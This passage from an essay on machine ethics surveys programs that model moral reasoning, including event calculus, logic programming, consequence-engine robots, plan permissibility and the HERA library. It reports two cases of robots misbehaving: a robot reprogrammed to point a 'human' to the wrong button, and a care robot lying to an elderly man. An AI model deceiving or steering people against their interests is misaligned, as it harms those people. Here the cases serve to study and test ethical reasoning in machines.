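The result nevertheless depends heavily on what Reeves wrote into the entries. E-2 applies to harm to "another party", and the rabbit counts as a party only because Reeves gave it a health goal. By the same rule, there would be an ethical reason against shooting the rabbit for dinner. His description of what was wrong with the plan also changed. In 1988, THUNDER classified the plan as taking advantage of a captive, because Reeves's entry for captors and captives included the rule that a captor should protect the captive's health. In the 1992 paper, it classified the plan as inhumane, a pattern for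 plans that do irreversible harm to someone's health for a less important goal. Most readers would accept either description, but the program could find only patterns that Reeves had defined.

Reeves tested THUNDER on very few stories. The 1988 version had about 4,800 lines of code and 300 dictionary entries. It needed seven knowledge structures to process the four-sentence rabbit story, which took 327 seconds of computing time with full tracing. It also handled the ironic stories from one of his earlier programs. The 1992 paper adds an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a political fanatic casts a spell to shrink every evil person in the world and shrinks himself. Reeves does not compare THUNDER's judgements with human readers' in these papers, so the papers show that the rules can produce sensible judgements about stories he chose, but not how often they would do so for other stories.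 THUNDER also did not store the lessons it derived, so it could not apply them to later stories.

The hospital case would be difficult for these rules. Threatening the owner helps the patient (E-1) and harms the owner (E-2). Both reasons are ethical, so ranking ethical reasons above pragmatic ones does not decide between them.

### Events, and what they start or end

A THUNDER schema specifies the harm that a plan does. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) wanted a program to derive the harm instead, from a description of the world that contains no ethics. They used the event calculus, a logic for representing events and the facts they start or end. To run it, they used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. Each set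 describes one possible course of events.

Some of their rules apply to any situation. In plain notation, and slightly simplified, they include:

```
a fact holds at the next moment   if an event starts it now
a fact holds at the next moment   if it holds now and no event ends it
an event is possible              if none of its conditions is missing
an automatic event occurs         if it is possible and no event
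                                  with priority over it is possible
```

An automatic event happens without the agent doing anything further, such as a train rolling on. The second rule is a default rule, so the programmer does not have to state that the people on the track are still alive at each moment until something kills them.

Berreby and colleagues tested the system on the trolley problem, a dilemma from moral philosophy. A train is heading for five workmen. The agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person, or push an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill him but stop the train. The scenario needs four entries:

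```
switch   condition:   the train is at the start of the main track
         ends:        the train is on the main track
         starts:      the train is on the side track

push     condition:   the onlooker is on the bridge
         starts:      the onlooker is on the main track

run      (automatic)
         condition:   the train is on a section of track
         starts:      the train is on the next section

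crash    (automatic)
         conditions:  the train is on a section; people are on that section
         ends:        those people are alive; the train is on that section
```

Nothing here states that a death is intended or wrong. When the agent throws the switch, the solver moves the train along the side track one section at a time until it hits the person there. The solver also derives that the switch prevented the crash with the five workmen. It uses a general rule that one event prevents a second if the first removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed was in place, and the second never happened. The program therefore doesn't need to simulate another course of events and compare the two to establish the hypothetical that the five would otherwise have died. It then applies the principle of double effect and permits the switch but not the push.

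Berreby and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model of the trolley problem by Pereira and Saptawijaya, who wrote separate rules for the switch and the push. The rule for the push stated that the killing was intentional, so the program did not infer this. Each new variation of the dilemma also needed a new program. In the event-calculus version, both acts share the entries for the train and the crash. If a user swaps the numbers of people on the two tracks, the switch becomes impermissible without any change to the rules.

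A new scenario reuses the general rules and brings its own entries. The threat in the hospital example could look like this:

```
threaten    condition:   the owner is present
            starts:      the owner is afraid

hand over   (automatic)
            conditions:  the owner has the keys; the owner is afraid
            starts:      the agent has the keys

drive       (automatic)
            condition:   the agent has the keys
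            starts:      the patient is at hospital; the owner is stranded
```

From these entries the program can derive that the threat caused fear, the fear led to getting the keys, and getting the keys led to reaching the hospital. Stranding the owner leads to nothing further. The programmer does not have to label anything a "means" or a "side-effect".

The format forces some odd choices. Driving has to be an automatic event because the agent acts only once, at the start. The owner's decision to hand over his keys is also automatic, so the program treats a frightened man's choice the same way it treats a rolling train. The format also has no natural place for the ambulance's 0.6 chance of arriving in time.

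In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) divided the system into four modules, which determine what happens, what caused what, which events are good or bad, and which acts are permissible. They applied eight ethical principles to a new medical dilemma, using largely the same rules for events and causes. They represented the treatments' success rates as headcounts, such as 15 cures among 100 patients. They left plans with more than one action for later work.

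### Plan libraries with ethical annotations

The 2017 framework assesses actions but does not determine what an agent does with the assessment. Programs that control agents often use a different kind of library. In the common belief-desire-intention approach, the program stores the agent's beliefs and goals together with a library of ready-made plans. Each plan has a trigger, a context and a series of steps. When the trigger occurs, the program picks a plan whose context fits and carries out its steps. If the plan fails, the program can try another.

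A programmer can attach an ethical annotation to each plan. In this illustration, the annotation lists the duties that the plan breaches:

```
trigger:   new goal: the patient is at hospital
context:   the agent has a phone
steps:     call an ambulance; wait with the patient
breaches:  none

trigger:   new goal: the patient is at hospital
context:   the agent can drive
steps:     get a car; drive the patient to hospital
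breaches:  none

trigger:   new goal: get a car
context:   an unattended car is within reach
steps:     start the car
breaches:  respect for property

trigger:   new goal: get a car
context:   a car's owner is present
steps:     threaten the owner; take the keys
breaches:  respect for property; not threatening people
```

The program could then choose the plan with the least serious breach and move to a worse one only if the better plan failed or did not fit. The program reads the annotation and does not have to simulate anything, so the choice is quick, which matters when a robot has to act within seconds.

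The program can also easily choose wrongly, because going by car appears as innocent as calling an ambulance. The breaches are annotated on the plans for getting a car, which the program consults only later. To avoid this error, it would have to pass the annotations of the smaller plans up to the larger plan before choosing. THUNDER does something similar when it includes the harm of threatening in its evaluation of a bank robbery.

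Plans of this kind usually list the actions to take but not what will be true afterwards. The ambulance plan breaches no duties, for example, but the library does not record that the patient may arrive too late. A fixed annotation can also be wrong in unusual circumstances. Taking a car normally breaches a duty about property, but it may endanger a life if the owner is a midwife on her way to a birth. The programmer could add conditions to the annotation, but each one makes the library more like the event calculus, which represents effects explicitly.

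Holmes and Winston avoid part of this problem in PERSONATE, because the program checks a method's consequences for wrongs instead of relying on a fixed annotation.

### How much of the moral reasoning moves to the program

Berreby and colleagues say they want to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They criticise most earlier work, including models in the belief-desire-intention tradition, for giving the program moral conclusions that it should have derived. Their criticism applies to a plan with a hand-written list of breaches. Their own system derives more, working out from the tracks and the train which deaths an act causes and which it prevents, for both the switch and the push.

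One objection is that somebody still has to tell the program which events are bad, and that calling an effect "harm" or an act "stealing" already decides much of the case. In the 2015 system, an event is undesirable if it violates a right, and the programmer lists the rights and specifies which events violate them.

In the stolen car example, the program's verdict can depend on how the programmer describes the same facts. Suppose the programmer writes that taking the car violates the owner's right to property. The act is then undesirable in itself, and the program rejects it under the first condition of double effect, before it weighs the benefit to the patient. Now suppose the programmer writes that taking the car only moves it, and that a later event, the owner finding himself stranded, violates his right. The act itself is now neutral, so the program weighs one stranded owner against one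 patient. It permits the act because its rule forbids an act only when it harms more people than it helps. Berreby and colleagues make a choice of this kind when they treat pushing someone as neutral in itself, unlike stealing or lying, and assign the onlooker's death to the crash.

Even the name of an event can determine the verdict. In the medical dilemma, a doctor chooses between three experimental treatments, each of which cures some patients and leads to the deaths of others. One of the eight principles forbids any act that results in an event called "kill". Berreby and colleagues gave the patients' deaths that name, so the principle forbids all three treatments. If they had called the event "die", the same principle would have permitted all three. Many doctors would say that nobody killed a patient who died in a properly run trial.

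The 2017 paper also compares the results of two definitions of a good event. Under the first, an event is good if it displays helpfulness. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. Under the second, an event that involves people is good unless it violates their right to life. The totals below follow from these definitions when every patient counts equally.

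| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Changing the definition reverses the order of the treatments. A principle that permits only the act with the best total selects Gamma under the first definition and Alpha under the second, although Alpha kills more patients than it cures. Across the eight principles and three treatments, 4 of the 24 verdicts change.

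Defenders of the approach can reply that the labels are at least visible, so anyone who finds it absurd that Alpha wins can trace the result to the 65 unchanged patients, each of whom counts as a good outcome because nobody violated their right to life. They can then dispute that label and run the program again. Reeves also made the dependence on values explicit. He regarded value judgements as neither true nor false, and expected a Catholic and a samurai to evaluate a student's suicide differently. He therefore kept the ranking of values separate from the rules that apply it.

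This is a good reply to the complaint that labels already assume a verdict, but it only helps if someone reads the labels and understands their effects. The 65 unchanged patients are easy to overlook until the totals look odd. The people affected by the labels may also have no say in them. Rolf and Crook warn in *What if* that the ethical rules designers build into a robot may reflect their own preferences more than those of the people around it. They also describe a case with no label to dispute. A household robot that has only fetched its owner's things may have no concept of possession. If its owner sends it to get cash from a bank machine and it cannot make a withdrawal, it might take the money without recognizing that as theft.

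The framework therefore has the program work out consequences and apply principles to them, while the programmer still supplies the moral premises. How much reasoning is left for the program depends on whether the programmer labels states or acts. If the programmer labels states such as being dead or stranded, people who disagree about the car can often still agree on the entries, and the program has to derive what the act leads to. If the programmer labels the act "stealing", there may be nothing left to derive. Some moral views require labelling the act itself, such as the view that lying is wrong whatever its results.

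## Generating the alternatives

To judge an act, a program needs alternatives to compare it with. It can generate them by starting from the present facts and working out what would follow from each method open to the agent. It can also start from a record of what happened, change one event, and work out what would have happened instead.

Both ways use the same rules but may use different facts. In the hospital case, an agent deciding what to do can assume that an ambulance will get through, because he hasn't heard that the bridge is down. Someone judging him the next day may know that the bridge had collapsed an hour before his decision, so calling an ambulance would have achieved nothing.

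Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya have written some programs that reason about the future and others that reason about the past. They use logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer derives what follows from them.

### Proposing, excluding and ranking acts

The programs in Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* use abduction, which means finding hypotheses that would account for something, as a doctor reasons from a rash to measles. In a moral problem, the hypotheses are acts the agent might perform, and the program works out what each would lead to.

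They programmed six versions of the trolley problem, some with several variants. In the footbridge version, a man named Ian stands on a bridge above the track, next to a heavy man named John. In one variant there is also a heavy rock within Ian's reach. In plain notation, and slightly simplified, the rules are:

```
Ian can watch              always
Ian can shove X            if X is near him
X is on the track          if Ian shoves X
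X stops the train          if X is on the track and X is heavy

ending: five die           if Ian watches
ending: five saved by an   if X stops the train
  intentional killing        and X is human
ending: five saved, with   if X stops the train
  no intentional killing     and X is an object
```

The first two rules generate the options. Ian has three, since X can be John or the rock and he can also just watch. A search only for acts that save the five would leave out watching, so Pereira and Saptawijaya use a constraint that requires every scenario to reach an ending, good or bad. A second constraint discards any scenario that contains an intentional killing. A preference rule then compares the deaths in the scenarios that remain.

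| Option | Ending | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shove John | Five saved, John dies | Discards it under the constraint on intentional killing |
| Watch | Five die | Keeps it at first, then discards it because another option costs fewer lives |
| Shove the rock | Five saved, nobody dies | Recommends it |

The order of these steps matters. Suppose the rock is absent and a program ranks the options by number of deaths before applying the constraint. It discards watching, because five deaths are worse than one. It then applies the constraint, discards shoving John, and has no option left.

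Pereira and Saptawijaya found a subtler problem in a variant where either John or the rock is near Ian, but not both. The program generates scenarios for both possibilities. Their usual preference rule would discard watching even when John is near, because shoving the rock is better, but then Ian has no rock to shove. They replaced this rule with one that discards watching only when the rock is near. An alternative should count against an act only if the agent could have chosen it in the same circumstances.

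The programs' results agreed in all six cases with the majority judgements that the legal scholar John Mikhail summarised in 2007. This is good evidence that the rules express the principle of double effect correctly for these cases, but it provides little evidence that the programs can find options, because Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a rule for each act in the story.

### Changing one past event

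Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* considers alternatives to past events by adapting a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, without its probabilities. Their example is a forest fire. A storm brings lightning and blows dry leaves to the ground, and either lightning or a barbecue can set the leaves alight. The question is whether the forest would have burned without the lightning.

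1. **Abduction.** The program looks for an explanation of what people observed, namely the lightning, the fire and the leaves on the ground. It finds two: a storm alone, or a storm and a barbecue. It adopts one of them and adds it to its facts.
2. **Intervention.** It sets the lightning to false and blocks the rule by which the storm would produce it. The storm itself stays, and so do the leaves on the ground.
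3. **Prediction.** It derives what follows. If the storm was the only cause, the forest does not burn. If there was also a barbecue, it burns anyway.

The second step keeps the change small. If the program also removed the storm, the leaves would not have fallen, and the answer would be about a calm day instead of a stormy day without lightning. Pereira and Saptawijaya block the rule temporarily instead of deleting it, because the program may need it later to justify its answer.

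The first step can determine the answer before the program changes anything. When several explanations fit, the programmer has to supply a constraint or preference to select one. Pereira and Saptawijaya call this a pragmatic issue. In a moral case, this choice could determine whether someone is to blame. Suppose a bystander called nobody, the patient died, and witnesses saw no traffic on the bridge that afternoon. Perhaps the bridge was down, in which case a call would have made no difference, or perhaps the afternoon was quiet, in which case a call might have saved the patient.

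In *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya note that counterfactuals can also justify an agent's past choice by showing that the alternatives would have been worse, or no better. In *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality* (2016), they extend this to agents who lacked some knowledge. For example, a driver who took a stranger's car might say that he would have used the ambulance across the street if he had known about it.

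A program may struggle with questions of blame if it has no general way to work out what would have happened had the agent acted differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) makes this objection to the event-calculus system of Berreby and colleagues, which does have a rule for working out what an act prevented.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's procedure evaluates counterfactuals, but the user has to supply the "if". The program can work out what would have happened without the lightning, but it doesn't select the lightning as the event to change. They discuss an extension in which the program would find the change itself, again by abduction.

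### Robots that simulate before they act

Logic programs derive consequences from rules. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol instead gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, in which it tries out each possible next action before it moves. Winfield, Blum and Liu call this mechanism a consequence engine in *Towards an ethical robot*, and argue that a robot that has one can sometimes choose to put itself at risk for a person's sake.

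The test used e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One e-puck had the consequence engine and a target to reach. Others acted as humans and headed for a hole. Winfield (2025) explains in a talk that the hole was only a danger zone on the floor. The robot with the consequence engine could save a "human" only by getting in its way, which worked because e-pucks turn aside to avoid collisions.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the engine could score outcomes: 0 if everyone is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but under these scores risking one is better than letting someone fall. With one "human" in danger, the robot succeeded in every run. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the differences to noise, which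 "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes a run in which the robot dithered and saved neither. This can happen when a robot chooses its next action afresh at every moment, because nothing commits it to finishing a rescue it has begun.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) applied the idea to Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the e-puck program had evaluated every action on a grid of possible positions, whereas the Nao program evaluated at most five. The Nao program first used the other robot's gaze to predict which of two locations that robot was walking to. The options were the two locations and three points along the other robot's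 predicted path. The program dropped any point that the other robot would reach first. It simulated the remaining options about once a second and switched to a new one only if its score was at least 0.2 above the next best, which reduced switching back and forth.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments based on Asimov's laws and plotted five runs of each.

| Situation | What the robot did |
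|---|---|
| Its own goal is dangerous; nobody has given an order | Went to the safe location |
| The "human" orders it to the dangerous location | Obeyed |
| The "human" walks towards danger | Stepped into its path |
| The same, but the "human" has ordered the robot elsewhere | Stepped into its path first, then obeyed |

These results show that the loop of generating, simulating and choosing works on real hardware, but they show less about how it would work with people, because the "human" was a second Nao. The program predicted that this Nao would walk in a straight line and stop within half a metre of the first, and it was right because the second Nao had exactly that behaviour. A real person might walk round the robot. Testing with people would be the obvious next step, but *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that even checking whether such a robot's ethics are correct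 takes expensive and careful experiments.

### How fast the number of plans grows

The robots choose one action at a time. Many real methods take several steps, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent can take any of 5 actions at each step, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible four-step plans, 15,625 six-step plans and 390,625 eight-step plans. If another person can respond to each step in two ways, the four-step problem has 10,000 possible courses of events.

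This matters most for a robot that has to act in time. If it could simulate five plans a second, simulating 625 would take just over two minutes. The Nao that played the human walked at about 3 cm a second, so it would cover 3.75 metres in that time, more than the length of the 3-metre arena.

Conditions on methods remove many plans before the program examines them. In one of Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley variants, the agent can watch, throw a switch, or shove a man onto a side track. Choosing one of these three acts at each of two steps would give nine combinations. But the agent can shove the man only after throwing the switch, and only if the side track is empty, so three plans remain: watch, throw the switch, or throw the switch and then shove the man.

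A program can also ignore rules that are irrelevant to the question. Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a town where the library closes at weekends or during a strike, and the museum closes when important guests visit. A program that works backwards from "the library is closed" never checks the rule about the museum. PERSONATE similarly saves work by considering only methods that serve the same goal.

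Storing results helps when the same subproblem keeps coming up. In another of their examples, a storm helps explain both why lightning hit a plane and why the plane crashed. Their program works out the causes of the storm once and stores them for reuse. A planner could do the same with "get a car". If a four-step problem splits into two independent halves, the program needs to examine only 25 + 25 = 50 partial plans instead of 625. In moral problems, though, the halves are often not independent. For example, if the agent gets a car by threatening its owner, the owner may call the police, who then stop the car on its way to the hospital.

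Moral rules can also shorten the search, depending on what they forbid. An absolute ban on one of the five methods leaves 4⁴ = 256 plans. A ban on using harm as a means shortens the search less, because the program must first work out what purpose each harm serves.

The most drastic solution is to consider only a handful of options, as the Nao program does. Vanderelst and Winfield defend this by citing research in which a model of human reasoning fitted best when it assumed that people evaluate at most two or three strategies at once. That may be enough for a quick decision, but someone judging the decision afterwards has more time and can fairly ask about options the agent overlooked.

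### Doing nothing as an option

Pereira and Saptawijaya include watching as an option in every trolley case, so the program always has something to recommend, even when the constraint rules out every other act. For example, when the only way to stop the train is to drop a man in front of it, the constraint leaves only watching.

However, the ending they give to watching records only that five people die, whereas the endings of other acts also record whether the act involved an intentional killing. The constraint therefore can't exclude watching, even when the agent watches because he wants the five to die.

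*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) shows how much harm a robot can do by staying still. In the experiment, one Nao again plays a human, who has to choose between a button that brings a reward and one that brings a penalty. A second Nao knows which is correct. It can go to either button, point to either button or do nothing, and it predicts where both robots will end up in each case.

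The ethical version of the robot pointed to the correct button when the "human" headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the robot preferred bad outcomes for the "human". This version pointed to the wrong button when the "human" headed for the correct one, and did nothing when the "human" was already heading for the wrong one. They plotted three runs for each starting choice, and both versions behaved as designed.

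Both robots therefore stand still some of the time, and a record of their movements would look the same at those moments. But the ethical robot stands still when pointing would not help, while the aggressive robot stands still when it would. A program can detect this difference only if it generates pointing as an alternative to standing still.

The programmer also has to decide what counts as doing nothing. The robot at the buttons does nothing by staying where it is, while a commuter who passes the patient does nothing by walking on to work. If a program represented the commuter's inaction as waiting beside the patient, it might count company and comfort that he never gave.

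### When the best option is missing

All these methods compare an act only with the options the program has generated. In the footbridge case, suppose the programmer forgets to state that the rock is near Ian. The program can't generate the option of shoving the rock, so it rejects shoving John, as before, and recommends watching. Five people die although Ian could have saved them without harming anyone, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

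The hospital library could fail in the same way. If it has no entry for the ambulance, taking the stranger's car may look like the only acceptable way to get the patient there. If a judge condemns an act only when a better alternative was available, a missing option can make the verdict too lenient but never too harsh. The program can make the opposite error by generating an option the agent did not have. For example, it might blame a driver for not calling an ambulance when his phone was dead.

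Checking the program's reasoning does not solve this problem. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine for a simulated five-by-five grid and examined it with a model checker, a tool that goes through every possible run of a program. One property they specified was that the engine selects an action that lets a human fall only if the alternatives would also let one fall. A program can satisfy this property even if its set of alternatives is poor. They could not prove that no human ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human, and the robot could move only in a straight line. A two-move detour might have worked in some of those cases, since the humans took a step only half the time, but the engine considered only single moves.

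The Nao experiments have a similar gap. The robots could speak, and the "human" used speech to give orders, but the robot's five options were all places to walk to, so it could not generate the option of calling out a warning.

We often forgive people for overlooking an option, but the excuse depends on what they knew or could reasonably have thought of. Someone who panics beside a dying patient, for example, may not think of the ambulance station round the corner. If a programmer forgets to include calling for help in the library, the program will classify the agent as excused even if he knew he could call.

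Some versions of double effect explicitly require a harmful act to be unavoidable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, add this condition in words but leave it out of their formal version because it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) later completes the formalisation with a reasoning algorithm that it describes as quite simple and in need of better heuristics. Even a perfect algorithm could show only that an act was unavoidable given the facts and rules in the program.

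Pereira and Saptawijaya's system can query an outside source, such as a sensor or another program, and then generate its options again, because an answer may rule out old options or make new ones possible. If an answer showed that a rock was near Ian, the system could add the option of shoving the rock, but only because it already has a rule that Ian can shove whatever is near him. A program can't generate options that no rule covers, so the programmer can have it report "no better option among the four I examined" and list the four, so that a reader who knows of a fifth can object.

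## Telling a harmful means from a harmful side-effect

Once a program has generated the alternatives, it can work out what each harm contributes to each plan, which the principle of double effect depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the principle to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than necessary. A common modern example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to demoralise the enemy, while the other bombs a military target and foresees that the blast will kill the same number of civilians. Defenders of the principle think the first pilot acts wrongly and the second may be justified.

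In a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act in itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

A library of means-ends rules suits the third condition because the rules record what each effect contributes to the goal. In the hospital example, a program can delete the threat's effects one at a time, rerunning the plan each time to check whether the patient still arrives.

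| Deleted effect | What happens then | Role of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is afraid | He keeps his keys, and the patient does not arrive | Means |
| The owner is stranded | The agent drives off, and the patient arrives | Side-effect |

To check the other conditions, the program needs information that the library does not contain. Somebody has to specify the agent's goal, which acts are wrong in themselves, and how to weigh the good against the bad.

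### Deleting an effect from a plan

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines this test for plans of any length. The definition starts from an initial state, a goal, and a set of actions with preconditions and effects. Some events, such as a tram moving forward, happen at fixed times without the agent doing anything. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial state to reach a state where the goal holds. Each action and fact also has a numerical moral value, which is negative if the action or fact is bad.

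A fact is a means to the goal if the plan achieves the goal but would fail if the program deleted that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions. When the program reruns the altered plan, it skips any action whose preconditions no longer hold. If it deletes the owner's fear, it skips taking the keys and driving, so the patient is still waiting at the end. Without this rule, the rerun would show only that the agent could not carry out the altered plan.

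The words "some of" matter when several actions have the same effect. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that an object is visible. Deleting the light from either action alone makes no difference, so the program has to delete it from both to show that light was a means. Always deleting every occurrence would not work, though. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting one changes it. The program therefore has to try every combination. A harm that occurs in one action needs only one check, but a harm that occurs in 20 actions has more than a million combinations.

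Under their version of double effect, a plan is permissible if:

- none of its actions is bad in itself;
- at least one part of the goal is good, and none is bad;
- no harm in the final state is a means to the goal;
- the values of the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

They applied this to the two standard trolley cases and found that pulling the lever is permissible. Pushing the man off the footbridge is not, both because they gave pushing a negative value and because his death is a means to saving the others.

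In the hospital example, suppose the patient's timely arrival is worth 10, the owner's fear −3 and his being stranded −2. The threat has a total of 5 but is impermissible, because the fear is a means. Quietly taking the car has a total of 8, and its only harm is a side-effect, so it is permissible if the act itself is neutral. If the programmer gives the act of taking someone's car any negative value, even −0.01, the first condition forbids it. Whether taking the car is permissible therefore depends on how the programmer labels the act, as in the event-calculus system.

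The test also examines only harms that are still present in the final state. If the owner has calmed down by the time the patient arrives, the test misses his fear. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that become true when a harm occurs and stay true. But suppose the threat causes both a temporary fear, which makes the owner hand over the keys, and a permanent fact that he has been frightened. Deleting the permanent fact would not stop him handing over the keys, so the program would classify that fact as a side-effect. To avoid this, the programmer has to make the rule for the keys depend on the permanent fact.

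The paper also establishes how hard it is to check a plan under each principle.

| Principle | What would make the plan impermissible | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | An action that is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | A harm that the agent could have avoided by skipping part of the plan | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | A harm that is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
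| Double effect | A harmful means, or a breach of one of the simpler conditions | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | A harm that some other plan would have avoided | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | A better final state that some other plan would have reached | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, here in proportion to the length of the plan. For a co-NP-complete problem, a program can quickly confirm a violation once it has found one, but every known method of proving there is none can take exponentially long. PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as finding a plan in the first place, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder than co-NP-complete ones. These are worst cases, and a short plan with one or two harms is easy to check under double effect.

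Double effect is easier to check than utilitarianism because the program only has to vary the plan it already has, but this means it misses better plans. Unlike the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the principle, the version for plans does not require the harm to be unavoidable. If the act itself counted as neutral, the program would permit taking the car even if an ambulance were certain to arrive in time. To check that the harm is unavoidable, the program would also have to search for other plans.

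### Deleting a person instead of an effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built double effect into the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for knowledge, belief, obligation and intention to the event calculus. For example, I(*a*, *t*, φ) means "agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ". In their simulations, the program uses three premises to derive that the agent intends to save certain people: the agent ought to save them in this situation, it believes that it ought to, and it knows that it is in this situation. The program then checks that it cannot derive an intention to cause anything bad.

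They use an example to explain why a program needs to represent intentions separately. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. The cars have the same options and utilities, but only the car without this preference complies with double effect. An outside checker therefore needs access to a system's intentions. If the system is a black box, the checker can only ask it about its intentions and would have to trust the answer.

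An effect *f* is a means to a later effect *g* if *g* no longer comes about once the program has removed every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in *f*. For example, to test whether a man's death was a means, the program removes every formula that mentions the man, not just those that describe his death.

The paper runs two trolley scenarios. In both, a trolley is heading for two people. The agent can either switch it to a track where it will kill a third person, or push the third person in front of it. Each death has a value of −1, and the net benefit has to exceed 0.5. Switching meets all the paper's formal conditions. Pushing fails only the condition that rules out using harm as a means.

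| | Switch the trolley | Push the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Test for means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking the act for prohibitions and bad intentions took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios together. These times would be acceptable in a conversation but too long for a car about to crash, and describing a real street would require far more than 39 formulae.

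Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect" and say it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. For example, hitting a window with a bat counts as a means to breaking the window partly because, without the window, there would be nothing to break.

The program would also misclassify a harm in the hospital example. The owner's fear and his being stranded both involve the owner, and if the program removes everything that mentions him, nobody hands over the keys and the patient does not arrive. Because the owner is stranded before the patient arrives, the program would classify both harms as means, although the plan does not need him to be stranded. When the agent quietly takes the car instead, the program correctly classifies stranding the owner as a side-effect, unless the programmer has named the car "the owner's car", in which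 case the program would remove the car along with the owner.

### HERA and its causal models

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a publicly available software library that checks acts against several ethical principles, including double effect and utilitarianism. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe the models it uses. Each act or consequence is a variable that is either true or false, and an equation states what makes each consequence true. The user also lists what the agent intends and assigns values to acts and consequences. A model of the threat could contain these equations:

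```
afraid    := threaten
keys      := afraid
in_time   := keys
stranded  := keys

intended:    in_time
```

The program tests whether one thing caused another by setting the first to false, overriding its equation, and recalculating the rest. If the second then becomes false, the first was a cause of it. Setting "afraid" to false makes "in_time" false, whereas setting "stranded" to false leaves it true, so this test gives the same result as the one for plans.

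In one of the paper's test cases, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it can't motivate him. He believes this, exercises and becomes healthy. The doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because his false belief is bad and is a means to his health. The group's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can explain such a verdict aloud by naming the condition the act violates.

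In another case, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three other people by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this. The heaviest person would have drowned anyway, so by this test throwing him overboard did not cause his death, and the program leaves the death out when it applies the principle. Many people would say that whoever threw him in killed him. Annie's broken window, with a second stone already in the air, raises the same problem. The paper mentions more elaborate definitions of causation for such cases but calls them irrelevant to its purposes.

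HERA also gives no verdict under double effect on refraining from an act, because refraining has no direct consequences in these models. It would therefore give no verdict on a bystander who watches the patient for half an hour. The paper acknowledges, among other limitations, that people have to build the models by hand and that the models do not represent the individuals whom an act affects.

### Kant's rule about using people

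*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) added those individuals to HERA. Kant's rule is never to treat a person merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. The extended models list the people involved and record whether each act or consequence affects them positively or negatively.

A person is treated as an end if at least one of the agent's goals benefits him and none harms him. Bentzen and Lindner define "treated as a means" in two ways. Under the narrow definition, a person is treated as a means if something that affects him helps cause the agent's goal. Under the broad one, he is treated as a means if any direct consequence of the act affects him. An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

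Both definitions forbid threatening the car's owner, since his fear helps achieve a goal from which he gains nothing. If the agent quietly takes the car, and the only effect on the owner is that he is stranded, the narrow definition permits it and the broad one forbids it. If the programmer records that taking the car itself affects the owner, both definitions forbid it, because taking the car causes the patient to arrive.

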